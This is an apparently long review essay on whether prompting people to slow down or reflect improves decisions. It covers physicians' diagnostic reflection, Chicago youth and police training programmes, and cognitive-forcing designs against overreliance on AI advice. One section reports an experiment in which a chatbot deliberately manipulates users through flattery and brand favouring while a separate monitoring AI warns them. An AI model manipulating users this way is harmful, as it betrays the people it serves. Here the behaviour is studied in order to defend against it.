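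Two later reviews give pooled estimates. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, found that guided reflection improved diagnostic decisions by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). They covered work published up to 2016, so their estimate does not include the null result from 2018. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covers 29 studies of a broader set of clinical reasoning tools. The pooled effect was 0.20 (interval 0.10 to 0.29) after the reviewers removed three studies that had trained people to use the tool before measuring its effect. Removing these studies reduced the wide variation in results.

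Accuracy in the 2018 student experiment had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so an effect of 0.38 standard deviations would correspond to about 9 or 10 more correct diagnoses per 100, and an effect of 0.20 to about 5. The smaller estimate combines different tools, so it does not show that deliberate reflection is less effective than Prakash and colleagues thought. Still, it is the safer guide to what a hospital could expect from introducing a reasoning tool. The 2022 reviewers could not identify any factor that led to larger improvements, so they offer little advice on the exact form the tool should take.

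The quality of the evidence is also a concern. In the 2016 review, Lambe and colleagues found that many reports gave little detail on how researchers had randomised participants or concealed the assignments. Most studies measured accuracy on written cases, and only one of the 28 took place in a hospital. Few participants were experienced doctors. The reviewers also could not separate the effect of following the steps from that of spending longer on a diagnosis.

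### Haste or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what causes physicians' diagnostic errors, and the cause affects whom reflection should help. If the cause is haste, more careful thought should help almost anyone. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues argue that the cause is a lack of knowledge, in which case reflection can help only physicians who know enough to recognise the right diagnosis when they consider it.

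Studies of past diagnostic errors suggest that haste, or at least careless reasoning, is often a cause. The 2016 review by Lambe and colleagues cites data from internal medicine suggesting that faulty reasoning contributes to about three quarters of diagnostic errors, mostly because physicians put the information together badly rather than because they knew too little. But the investigators knew that these cases had gone wrong, and Lambe and colleagues warn that hindsight can distort such judgements. Once an investigator knows that a patient had pericarditis, the patient's posture looks like an obvious clue that a careful physician would have noticed.

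Experiments that only slow physicians down give little support to the haste explanation. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe one by Norman and colleagues in which residents spent more time on their diagnoses but were no more accurate. In another, emergency physicians and residents were no more accurate under slower conditions without interruptions. A randomised trial with trainees and faculty also found no benefit from a slow-down strategy, even though the cases were designed to induce bias. These results agree with the online experiment by Isler and colleagues, in which a delay did not measurably improve answers to trick questions. They also make it less likely that extra time alone explains the residents' improvement with deliberate reflection.

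Missing knowledge explains some results better. In the 2012 analysis, residents and fourth-year students followed the same procedure, but only the residents benefited. The students had not yet started their clinical placements. In the skin experiment, final-year students who had already seen patients with skin conditions did benefit, so being a student does not in itself prevent a benefit.

Knowledge can also protect physicians from an error in advance. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho, de Faria and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 91 residents in Brazil, who practised on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, comparing alternative diagnoses and receiving feedback. A week later, the researchers tried to bias each resident towards one disease, either inflammatory bowel disease, which can cause chronic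 diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which can cause jaundice. They then tested all the residents on lookalikes of both diseases. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, residents without the relevant practice were twice as likely to give the misleading diagnosis, and their accuracy was 40% lower. All the residents had practised comparing diagnoses, so the protection came from practice with the particular diseases rather than from a general habit of comparing.

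The residents who corrected their own diagnoses in 2010 received no new facts about the patients or the diseases between their two attempts, so they must have had at least some of the knowledge they needed and failed to use it the first time. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, a 2023 review of the procedure, tentatively suggests that reflection activates or reorganises what a physician already knows. If so, how much reflection helps would depend on how hard the case is for that physician.

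This would explain why case difficulty seems to have opposite effects in different studies. Physicians have little to correct in a routine case, and earlier studies by Mamede and colleagues found benefits mainly in complex ones. In the skin experiment, students who reflected did clearly better than the comparison group on the easier pictures (77% correct against 60%) but not on the harder ones (23% against 17%, a difference that could be due to chance). The easier pictures were still hard enough that the comparison group got 40% of them wrong. The harder ones may have required knowledge that most of the students lacked.

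Almost any result can be made to fit the idea that reflection helps when a case is difficult but within the physician's knowledge. If reflection fails, the cases can be described afterwards as too easy to need it or too hard for the people doing it. A fair test would measure each physician's knowledge first and use it to predict who will benefit. Fink and colleagues came close when they tested students' knowledge before practice, but the students' scores did not predict how much they learned from reflecting. The study measured later skill, so the idea could still be right about immediate corrections. For now, the evidence for the idea comes mainly from comparing groups with different amounts of training.

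### When someone else suggests the diagnosis

Deliberate reflection starts with the physician's own first diagnosis, but in practice someone else may already have suggested one. Hartigan and colleagues describe how a diagnosis in a triage note can bias an emergency physician, and how the working diagnosis can bias the next physician when a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward. Careful thought does not always protect against this. They warn that physicians who reason slowly and analytically may override their own sound judgement and defer to a more senior colleague.

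None of the trials described so far tested reflection on a colleague's suggestion. *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* comes closest, because an outside source brought a disease to physicians' minds. In 2010, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Their average score was 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled the disease they had read about, and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease. They then diagnosed the misleading cases again using reflection. As in the earlier availability experiment, this was also their second look at the cases, so any improvement would be hard to credit to reflection alone.

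The residents were misled even though nobody had told them that the Wikipedia entry applied to these patients. A suggestion about a specific patient might influence them more, particularly if it came from someone they trusted. A warning may not be enough to counter it. In one study in the 2016 review, physicians became more accurate when they reconsidered a diagnosis after the researchers had removed a misleading detail from the case. Warning them to watch for misleading details had no effect.

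Another way to limit a colleague's influence is to get a second opinion from someone who has not heard the first. Hartigan and colleagues report that additional independent readings of screening mammograms modestly increased the number of breast cancers found. But each additional reading also adds another person's expertise, so the result does not show how much of the increase came from keeping the judgements separate.

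A physician could add a suggested diagnosis to the reflection table alongside her own alternatives. Suppose a colleague or an AI suggests a clot for the man with chest pain. She would first write down her own diagnosis, then list the findings for and against a clot and the expected findings that are absent. This would make her check the suggestion against the case, but it would not supply medical knowledge she lacked.

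The experiments with misleading cases cannot show how well structured reflection would work with a real adviser, because the cases residents reflected on always brought a wrong diagnosis to mind. A resident who became suspicious of every familiar diagnosis would have done well on those cases. The same suspicion would make her reject good suggestions from a colleague or an AI that is usually right. Students in the 2018 experiment abandoned 40 correct diagnoses, which shows that reasoning can also lead people to give up a right answer.

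## Field trials of programmes that teach people to slow down

Nearly all the diagnostic experiments used written cases and gave physicians time to work through a procedure. Researchers in Chicago have tested two programmes, one for teenage boys and one for police officers, on decisions that people make at school, in the street or on duty, often within seconds and with nobody there to remind them to think. Neither programme involves an adviser, but both teach people to question their first reading of a situation, which people also need to do when a recommendation is plausible but wrong.

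### Becoming a Man

The Chicago non-profit Youth Guidance developed the Becoming a Man programme for boys in poor neighbourhoods with high rates of violence. Groups of about eight boys meet a counsellor for an hour a week during the school day. Heller, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, describe the first exercise, in which the boys pair up and one holds a ball in his fist. The other has 30 seconds to get it, and almost always tries to force the fist open. The counsellor then points out that nobody asked for the ball. Boys tend to reply that asking would have failed or made them look weak, but their partners typically say they would have handed it over if asked.

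Most sessions begin with each boy talking about how his life is going and what he could do better. In other exercises, boys act out a quarrel over an unpaid $10 loan and discuss how it might have ended better. The counsellors try to get each boy to work out which kind of situation he is in, because standing up to a challenge may protect him on the street, but responding the same way to a teacher who tells him to be quiet will get him into trouble. They do not tell the boys never to fight, because a boy who never fights back may become an easy target in these neighbourhoods.

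Heller and colleagues ran two randomised trials. The first, in 2009–10, involved 2,740 boys in 18 schools and offered 27 sessions over a year. The second, from 2013 to 2015, involved 2,064 boys in nine high schools and offered up to 45 sessions over two years. In both, they randomly assigned boys within each school to the programme or to a control group that had access only to existing services. The outcomes came from school and police records rather than the boys' own accounts.

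| Effect on boys who attended | First trial, programme year | Second trial, second programme year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All arrests | −28% | −35% |
| Arrests for violent crime | −45% | −50% |
| School engagement (grades, attendance and enrolment) | +0.14 standard deviations | +0.10 standard deviations |

These figures compare boys who attended at least one session with similar boys in the control group. Only about half of the boys offered a place attended, so the average effect of the offer was roughly half as large. Some of the individual estimates were imprecise, but the reductions in total arrests and violent-crime arrests were statistically significant when Heller and colleagues combined the two trials.

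Arrests for disorderly conduct and for disobeying an officer did not change. These arrests should have fallen most clearly if the boys had committed just as many offences but learned to avoid arrest by dealing better with the police.

In the first trial, which had follow-up data, the effect on arrests disappeared after the programme ended. The effect on school engagement was still there a year later, at 0.19 standard deviations, and graduation rates rose by an estimated 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the definition of graduation. Only the highest graduation estimate was significant at the usual 5% level. The schooling gains do not show that the boys kept the habit of slowing down, because a boy who passed his courses during the programme year would have been closer to graduating even if he lost the habit afterwards.

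### The evidence that slowing down mattered

Besides practising how to slow down, the boys in the programme spend time with a supportive adult, learn relaxation techniques, visit colleges and discuss what it means to be a man. In the first trial, some also had after-school sports. Heller and colleagues could not test the effects of these elements separately, but they showed that sports were probably not the main cause of the reduction in arrests, which was not concentrated on days with sports sessions. In the second trial, attendance at sports fell by about 80% between the first and second years, while the effect on violent-crime arrests grew by more than half.

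Surveys from the first trial suggested that improvements in social skills, persistence or support from adults could explain only a small part of the effect. But fewer than half the boys answered, so the surveys cannot rule these explanations out.

To test directly whether the programme slowed boys down, Heller and colleagues had 490 participants in the second trial play a game for money. Each boy received ten one-dollar bills from a research assistant, then heard over a walkie-talkie that another student was taking six of them. The boy could then take money from that student, who did not exist. When he could answer at once, a typical boy in the control group took 1.1 seconds to name an amount. Boys who had attended the programme took about 80% longer, or roughly two seconds.

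In three other versions, the boys first had to spend 30 seconds doing a word puzzle, rating how selfish or generous the other student had been, or circling words for their own feelings. The programme's effect on decision time was about half as large in these versions. Heller and colleagues had predicted this, because boys who have learned to pause should differ less from the others when everyone has to pause. But the difference also narrowed with the puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about what the boys thought about during the pause.

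The boys who had attended did not take less money in return, and in the puzzle version they may have taken more. This counts against the idea that the programme simply made them gentler, and it fits the counsellors' refusal to tell boys never to fight back. But the game had no right answer, so it cannot show whether the extra second led to better choices. Extra time did not improve answers to trick questions in the experiment by Isler and colleagues, or diagnoses in the trials that only slowed physicians down.

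Heller and colleagues estimate that slower decisions account for about a third of the reduction in arrests. Their calculation has three parts:

share explained = (effect on decision time × link between decision time and arrests) ÷ effect on arrests = (0.33 × −0.17) ÷ −0.17 ≈ 0.33

The effects on decision time (measured on a logarithmic scale) and on arrests come from comparing randomly assigned groups. The link between them is only a correlation among boys in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.03. Slower decisions could therefore explain the whole reduction in arrests or none of it. Boys who were slower to answer may also have differed in other ways that made them less likely to be arrested.

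A third trial tested a related programme in Cook County's juvenile detention centre. Residents attended group sessions twice a day when they were not in school. They practised describing events as an outside observer would see them, and had to complete a "thinking report" whenever staff gave them a time-out for misbehaving. Heller and colleagues analysed 2,693 admissions for which random assignment had affected the chance of entering a unit with the programme. Being in such a unit reduced the chance of returning to detention within 18 months by 16 percentage points, or 21%.

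The thinking report is the element of these programmes most like a reflection prompt, because staff required it in response to a particular event. The benefit appeared after release, when nobody was asking for reports, which suggests the residents had learned something they could use on their own. But the units also rewarded good behaviour with tokens and required better-educated staff, so the trial cannot show how much the reports contributed.

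### Weaker results in other schools

The results for Becoming a Man look less consistent across a larger set of trials. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) gives preliminary results from four trials with 9,804 boys. The first two are the school trials described above.

| Trial | Boys in the trial | Share of boys with a place who attended | Overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
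| One-year programme, 2009–10 | 2,740 | 49% | Beneficial |
| Two-year programme, 2013–15 | 2,064 | 52% | Beneficial |
| Two-year programme, in schools that also tested maths tutoring, 2013–15 | 2,633 | 50% | No benefit, or possibly harmful |
| First year of the programme for a new intake, 2014–15 | 2,367 | 31% | Mixed |

Across all four, the estimated reduction in violent-crime arrests for boys who attended was between 19% and 37%, depending on when the researchers measured it. School engagement improved by between 0.03 and 0.08 standard deviations. Only the larger figures were statistically significant. The programme had almost no effect on property and drug crimes. This pattern would make sense if the programme helps mainly in heated confrontations, since people are more likely to plan a theft or a drug sale.

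The result from the tutoring schools is the hardest to explain, because the trial ran at the same time as one of the successful trials and about the same share of boys attended. A few schools with extreme results in some years account for part of the apparent harm, and the estimates are uncertain. The researchers also considered whether these schools were better organised, were in safer neighbourhoods or gave the control group more support. None of the explanations they had checked by 2018 accounted for the difference.

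The trials also cannot show whether the boys in the tutoring schools failed to slow down, or slowed down without benefiting. The researchers played the money game only with boys from the successful trial. In a later survey of 1,238 boys from both trials, the programme had no significant effect on how automatically they said they reacted. The University of Chicago Crime Lab suggests that boys may not be able to report accurately what they do in the moment. That explanation is reasonable, but the case for slowing down then depends heavily on one game.

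Growth may also have weakened the programme. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Challenges to Social Impact*, compared its effects in different years with the number of boys taking part across the city. The effects seemed smaller in years when more boys took part, and were no longer distinguishable from zero, though the data were also compatible with no decline. Bhatt and colleagues point out that good counsellors are scarce and that much of their work depends on judgement, which is hard to write down for others to copy. A prompt on a screen would not have this problem, because every user could get the same one.

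### Teaching police officers to consider other explanations

Much like Becoming a Man, the police training teaches people to reconsider what they think is happening. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023) argue in *A Cognitive View of Policing* that the mental demands of police work can lead officers to jump to conclusions. For instance, an officer who calls out to a man and gets no reply may conclude that the man is being defiant when he has not heard. The training taught officers to consider different interpretations of such situations more deliberately. Dube and colleagues evaluated it in a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago officers.

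Dube and colleagues report that, in laboratory assessments, trained officers were more likely to consider a wider range of evidence and came up with more explanations for people's behaviour. This is better evidence about reasoning than the boys' decision times because it shows what the officers considered, not just how long they took. Still, listing more explanations doesn't necessarily make an officer better at picking the right one.

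Dube and colleagues also found that the training reduced uses of force and discretionary arrests (those an officer can choose not to make) by 23%, and arrests of Black civilians by 11%. Officers' overall activity did not change, so the reductions did not come simply from doing less police work. Officers were also less likely to be injured on duty. One might have expected more injuries if the training had made them hesitate in dangerous situations.

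These results suggest, encouragingly, that officers did more than become cautious, but they do not prove it, because arrest counts do not show which arrests were justified. Suppose that discretionary arrests fall from 100 to 77. If the 23 missing arrests would all have been mistakes, the officers' judgement improved, but if they were a random selection, the officers became more reluctant to make arrests without getting better at telling when one was needed.

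The size of the reduction also does not show how long it lasted. The effect of Becoming a Man on arrests disappeared once the first programme ended, so officers too might need regular practice.

### A trained habit and a single prompt

Both Chicago programmes are what Buçinca and colleagues call educational strategies, which people have to apply later by themselves. A request to explain one's answer before accepting an AI's recommendation is what they call a forcing function. The Chicago results therefore do not show that such a request would work, even if the programmes succeeded mainly because they taught boys to slow down. Boys who took part in the second trial's programme attended an average of 17 sessions in the first year and 21 in the second. They practised on many kinds of conflict and heard how other boys had read the same situation. Users who are asked to explain their answer in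 a text box do not get this practice or hear how others read the situation.

A prompt has the advantage that people don't have to remember to pause. To use what he has learned, a boy must first notice that his usual response may be wrong, and Becoming a Man teaches him to treat anger as one sign of this. AI advice may provide no such sign, because a wrong recommendation can be worded as calmly and as well as a right one. Someone who reliably pauses when provoked might never think to do so when reading a chatbot's answer. A prompt would make them pause, although it could not ensure that they thought carefully.

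The two approaches also cover different decisions. Bhatt and colleagues use "scope" to mean the share of a person's relevant decisions that a programme affects. Training can have a wide scope if people apply it at home, at school and on the street. A prompt affects only the decisions people make in the tool that displays it, but it can appear every time. Bhatt and colleagues use surgical checklists to show how much programmes can achieve by targeting repeated decisions in one setting, since research has linked checklists to large reductions in infections, injuries and deaths. However, a checklist can list the exact steps a surgeon should take, while someone who sees a reflection prompt still has to find the right answer.

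Finding the right explanation may be harder with AI advice than in the situations the Chicago programmes deal with. The boy who wants the ball can check his first impression by asking for it, and the officer can do the same by calling out again to the man who did not reply. Someone judging a hotel review cannot ask the reviewer whether he stayed there, so a habit of considering other explanations may only leave her with more possibilities.

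An experiment could separate the effect of a habit of reflecting from the effect of a prompt to reflect by randomly assigning people to training, a prompt, both or neither. Researchers would give them right and wrong advice immediately afterwards and again some months later, with the prompt removed for half of those who had been using it. If training helped only alongside the prompt, people would have learned how to reflect but not when. If the prompt helped only while it was on the screen, it would not have created a habit, though it might still be worth keeping.

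## Making people decide, wait or ask before they see the AI's advice

Research on forcing functions for AI advice largely begins with the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They knew of no earlier design made specifically to reduce overreliance on AI and shown to work. Their designs changed only whether and when the advice appeared. Participants did not practice for months, as the boys in Chicago did, or fill in a reflection table.

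### The meal experiment

Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, then chose its replacement from another list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

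Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates. For example, it might miss the rice in a meal of salmon, rice and asparagus and suggest replacing the asparagus, which has hardly any carbohydrates. To catch this error, a participant would have to notice that the rice was missing from the AI's list of ingredients.

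Some participants worked without the AI. Others received explained advice as soon as the question appeared. This advice listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. A second version also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain.

The three forcing designs used the same explanation but did not show it at first. In the first, participants made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answers. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

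Buçinca and colleagues expected people who had already answered to be curious about why the AI disagreed. They thought people who had to wait might form a guess and then check whether the explanation supported it. They also thought people who had asked for advice might read it more closely. Earlier research had found that people can resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their first idea.

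None of the three forcing designs asked participants to give reasons of any kind, though some accounts of the experiment say that participants explained why the AI might be wrong. Participants who had to wait 30 seconds could spend the time thinking about something else. The results are therefore evidence about the timing of advice and access to it, not about self-explanation or about listing findings against an answer, as physicians do in deliberate reflection.

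Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 199. They excluded 49 who had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report. Each participant answered 12 scored questions under each of two randomly chosen designs, and the AI was wrong on three of every 12.

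### Better on the AI's errors, no better overall

The results are clearest for the first choice, which ingredient to remove. The last row of this table is approximate because it is calculated from the other two rows.

| Right ingredient removed | No AI | Explained advice | Forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
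| Questions where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with an explanation almost never found the right ingredient, although about half of the people working alone did. Making people decide, wait or ask before they saw the advice narrowed this 41-point gap by 19 points. It also reduced how often people chose the wrong ingredient the AI suggested, from 64% to 48%.

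Over all questions, however, forcing brought no detectable gain. The two results are compatible because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and people under forcing seem to have followed its good advice less often. In 1,000 questions, forcing would produce about 48 more right answers on the 250 where the AI was wrong, and about 38 fewer on the 750 where it was right. The net gain is about 10 right answers, or one percentage point. At these rates, forcing would stop helping overall if the AI were right about 79% of the time, though the published figures are rounded, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 75% to 84%.

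Both groups did worse than if they had accepted every AI suggestion, which would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues proposed using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and suggested using the AI's uncertainty to help identify them. Based on the table, this could have produced an accuracy of at most about 61% here, with forcing on exactly the questions where the AI was wrong and explained advice on the others. Hiding the advice on the questions where the AI was wrong would have raised accuracy to about 66%.

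People were better at telling right advice from wrong when they were forced to decide, wait or ask before seeing it. People given explained advice chose the AI's ingredient about 72% of the time when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, a difference of 8 points. With forcing, the difference was about 19 points. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well people tell the two apart, also rose from about 0.22 to 0.49, which greater caution alone would not produce.

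But these results could arise without anyone examining the advice more closely. Someone who ignored the AI and recognised rice as the main source of carbohydrates would agree with it when it was right and disagree when it was wrong. Two of the forcing designs gave people time to find the ingredient themselves, and the third let them skip the advice. Forcing may therefore have worked mostly by preserving people's own judgement, which is useful, but less so than teaching them to spot a bad recommendation.

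The results were weaker when both choices were counted, including the replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both choices right from 3% to 9%, but the share who followed the AI on both fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The claim that forcing significantly reduced overreliance therefore depends on the result for the first choice.

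The experiment also cannot show which form of forcing works best, because the three designs did not differ significantly on any measure. This matters most for the 30-second wait, since delays had no measurable effect on answers to trick questions or on physicians' diagnoses. If waiting did help here, that may be because the answer was visible in the picture and people had little else to look at. The waits also added up to six and a half minutes over 13 questions, including one for practice, in a study that took people 15 minutes on average.

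Miller offers another explanation for why forcing recovered less than half of what people lost. He thinks these designs still center on the machine's recommendation, because they explain only that recommendation and give no information about the other options. When the AI missed the rice, it displayed information only about replacing asparagus. The figures for asparagus were accurate, so a participant could study the explanation and find nothing wrong with it.

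### Who disliked forcing, and who gained from it

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that best reduced overreliance. The average ratings support this only in part. On a five-point scale, trust in the AI was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with explained advice, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant. People found the task about equally difficult (2.84 and 2.86). Only the rating of the system's complexity differed significantly, at 2.95 with forcing and 2.64 without.

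The evidence for the trade-off relies more on correlations. People who trusted the AI less, or liked the system less, did better on the questions where it was wrong. But participants rated each design after using it, and someone who had just caught the AI overlooking the rice had good reason to trust it less. The correlation would then come from people noticing errors, and would be little evidence of whether forcing put them off.

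Need for cognition again complicates the findings. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score and analysed each half separately. When the AI was wrong, the results were as follows.

| | High need for cognition: explained advice | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explained advice | Low: forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
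| Both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Both halves improved significantly on the first measure, by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). Only the high scorers improved significantly on the second. Overreliance, the third measure, fell significantly only among the high scorers, but they had relied on the AI's wrong suggestions more to begin with. It fell by about a quarter in both halves.

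A significant result in only one half does not establish that the halves differ. Forcing probably helped both groups notice the AI's error, and the high scorers may have been better at completing the decision afterwards. Over all questions, neither group improved measurably. Only the high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than advice with explanations, so the people who could benefit most may be the hardest to persuade to use them.

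Later accounts usually drop these qualifications. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites the experiment for the general claim that people high in need for cognition benefit more from cognitive forcing. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* infers from it that forcing might be more acceptable in high-stakes fields because of the kind of people who work in them. The ratings give little support to that inference, since people who enjoy thinking liked forcing less.

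### Overreliance as a choice

Buçinca and colleagues gave a dual-process account of overreliance, in which it is a habit that forcing interrupts. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, treats it as a choice in which people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. For example, someone may accept a suggested reply to a casual message, but she will probably read a suggested reply to her boss carefully before sending it.

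In this cost-benefit account, a person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it, and she tends to pick the strategy that seems most worthwhile. A simplified version of the choice between checking and accepting is that she checks when

(1 − p) × d × V > c

where p is the share of advice that is right, d is the chance that checking will reveal and correct an error, V is what a right answer is worth to her, and c is the cost of checking in time and effort. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents and checking would correct 60% of errors. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a check is worth 1.5 cents. If it is right 95% of the time, a check is worth 0.3 cents, and accepting the advice unread may be perfectly sensible.

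Participants in the meal experiment had very little financial incentive to answer correctly. They earned a flat $2.50, and only the best performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus. Across the 260 people recruited, the bonuses averaged about 3.5 cents per person for 26 questions. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that checking the explanation in this task takes about as much effort as doing the task oneself. On this account, many participants had no good reason to check the explanation.

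Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with a total of 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because researchers can vary the effort of solving the problem separately from the effort of checking the answer. Finding the exit of a large maze alone may take a long time, but following a route already drawn takes only moments.

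In the first study, explanations did not affect overreliance when the maze was easy, which matched earlier research. As the mazes became harder, people who saw explanations relied on wrong answers less than people who saw only the AI's prediction. In two more studies, which varied how hard the explanations were to use, easier explanations reduced overreliance more. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes the different explanations. The most demanding gave turn-by-turn directions in words, which did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. Simpler ones drew the AI's route on the maze in red. In the simplest, the line changed from red to blue where the route ran into a wall, so participants could quickly see that the answer was wrong.

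The fourth study varied the payment for a correct answer, and people relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more. In the fifth, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money explanations were worth to people. Participants valued an explanation more when it was easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

These results are hard to explain if overreliance is only a habit that must be interrupted. In the hard mazes, explanations reduced overreliance even though people didn't have to wait for the advice or answer first. The effect of payment is weaker evidence, because a person with money at stake might interrupt her own habit. Buçinca and colleagues also write about people's motivation to think, so the habit and choice accounts overlap. They differ mainly in what a designer should do. If overreliance is a habit, the designer should interrupt it with a pause or a required answer,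 but if it is a choice, she should make errors easier to find.

The cost-benefit account is also consistent with the success of forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions change the costs by making mental effort necessary. Someone who has to answer first has already done the work, so she can compare her answer with the AI's with little extra effort. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds loses the time whether she thinks or not. But once the advice appears, she still has to work out which answer is right, and she gains very little by doing so. This would explain why people under forcing still followed the AI's wrong ingredient suggestions about half the time.

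Dual-process theory still has the better claim to the 2021 result, because Buçinca and colleagues used it to predict that forcing would help when the AI was wrong, while the cost-benefit account was applied afterwards. The cost-benefit account is also hard to refute, because whenever people fail to check, someone can conclude that checking wasn't worth the effort. The fifth maze study partly answers this objection, because it measured the value of explanations directly. But mazes are an easy case for the account, because anyone can see when a route crosses a wall. An AI's mistake on a chest X-ray has no such obvious visual sign.

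### Partial explanations

Two more recent experiments come close to testing the accounts against each other. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by Sander de Jong and colleagues, tested whether leaving something out of an explanation makes people think harder. In the first experiment, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a graph, which consisted of points joined by lines, with a number on each line. In the second, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both, an AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

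Partial explanations are mild forcing functions. Nobody has to wait or commit to an answer, but a person who wants to understand the suggestion has to work out the missing part. If active thinking protects people from bad advice, a partial explanation might protect them better than a full one, which they can accept without doing any work. But a full explanation should protect them better if what matters is how easy the advice is to check, because a person who can see the whole path only has to add up the numbers and compare the total with another route.

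Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This favours the cost-benefit account, at least for problems where a complete answer is easy to check. Working out the missing part of a partial explanation may still have helped people, but less than being given that information in a full explanation.

These results probably depend heavily on the choice of tasks. A careful person can check a shortest path or a spelling mistake from what is on the screen. De Jong and colleagues suggest that partial explanations could be valuable in medical diagnosis, where overreliance is dangerous. But a full explanation of a diagnosis may be long and persuasive without being easy to verify, so full explanations may not work better than partial ones there, and partial ones may not work better than none.

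People high in need for cognition again benefited more, this time from the AI's explanations in general. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites this result and the meal experiment as evidence that the effects of reflective support vary between users. Such designs assume that people prompted to reason independently will engage better with the AI's output, but some people may not.

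### Warnings with and without a written reply

Researchers have since extended forcing from single questions to plans for pieces of writing and whole conversations with chatbots. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested it against a manipulative chatbot. In their preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and did research for a work presentation. At set points in the conversation, the chatbot steered them towards a particular choice, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand.

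One group had no protection. The other four had an animated dog on screen, connected to a separate AI that monitored the conversation. Two of these groups saw a warning whenever the monitor detected manipulation, and the other two received a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand. Within each pair, one group only saw prompts to reflect, while the other had to type a response.

People without protection followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Warnings that did not require a response reduced this to 53.7%. People who had to respond to the warnings followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two rates. Neither of the two groups that had to respond in writing complied significantly less than the unprotected group.

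With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, so it does not prove that writing a response made warnings less useful. But if forced thought were the main protection, writing should have made the warnings more useful, and there was no sign that it did. A plausible reason, on the cost-benefit account, is that the warning already showed people where to look, which was the hard part, and typing a reply added work without making it easier to judge whether the hotel on offer was good.

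However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted only how often people followed manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may just have made people more suspicious of the chatbot. Although the warnings changed what people did, they did not measurably improve people's ability to recognise manipulation. Participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

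### A null result in psychiatry

The most discouraging test, by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), concerned decisions about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the study tried three forcing interventions with 373 participants, and none reduced the bias that came from the AI's recommendations. The interventions failed especially clearly among participants low in need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

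Biased advice is a harder test than the missing rice. A participant can spot a recognition error in a single case by comparing the AI's list with the plate. A biased AI treats one group of people differently from another, but each recommendation may look reasonable by itself, so someone would have to compare similar patients from different groups to detect the bias. A person who thinks carefully about one patient at a time could miss it completely, however often the interface makes her stop.

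People also can't verify a prediction of violence when they make the decision. This means d in the inequality is close to zero, so no realistic reward would make checking worthwhile, and forcing people to check would achieve little. Dual-process theory can explain the result only with an added assumption, either that the participants lacked the knowledge to correct the AI even when they thought analytically, or that the interventions did not get them to think analytically. The interventions failed more among people low in need for cognition, which would fit the second possibility because these people are the most likely to sit through a pause without using it. It also fits the cost-benefit account, because they find mental effort more burdensome.

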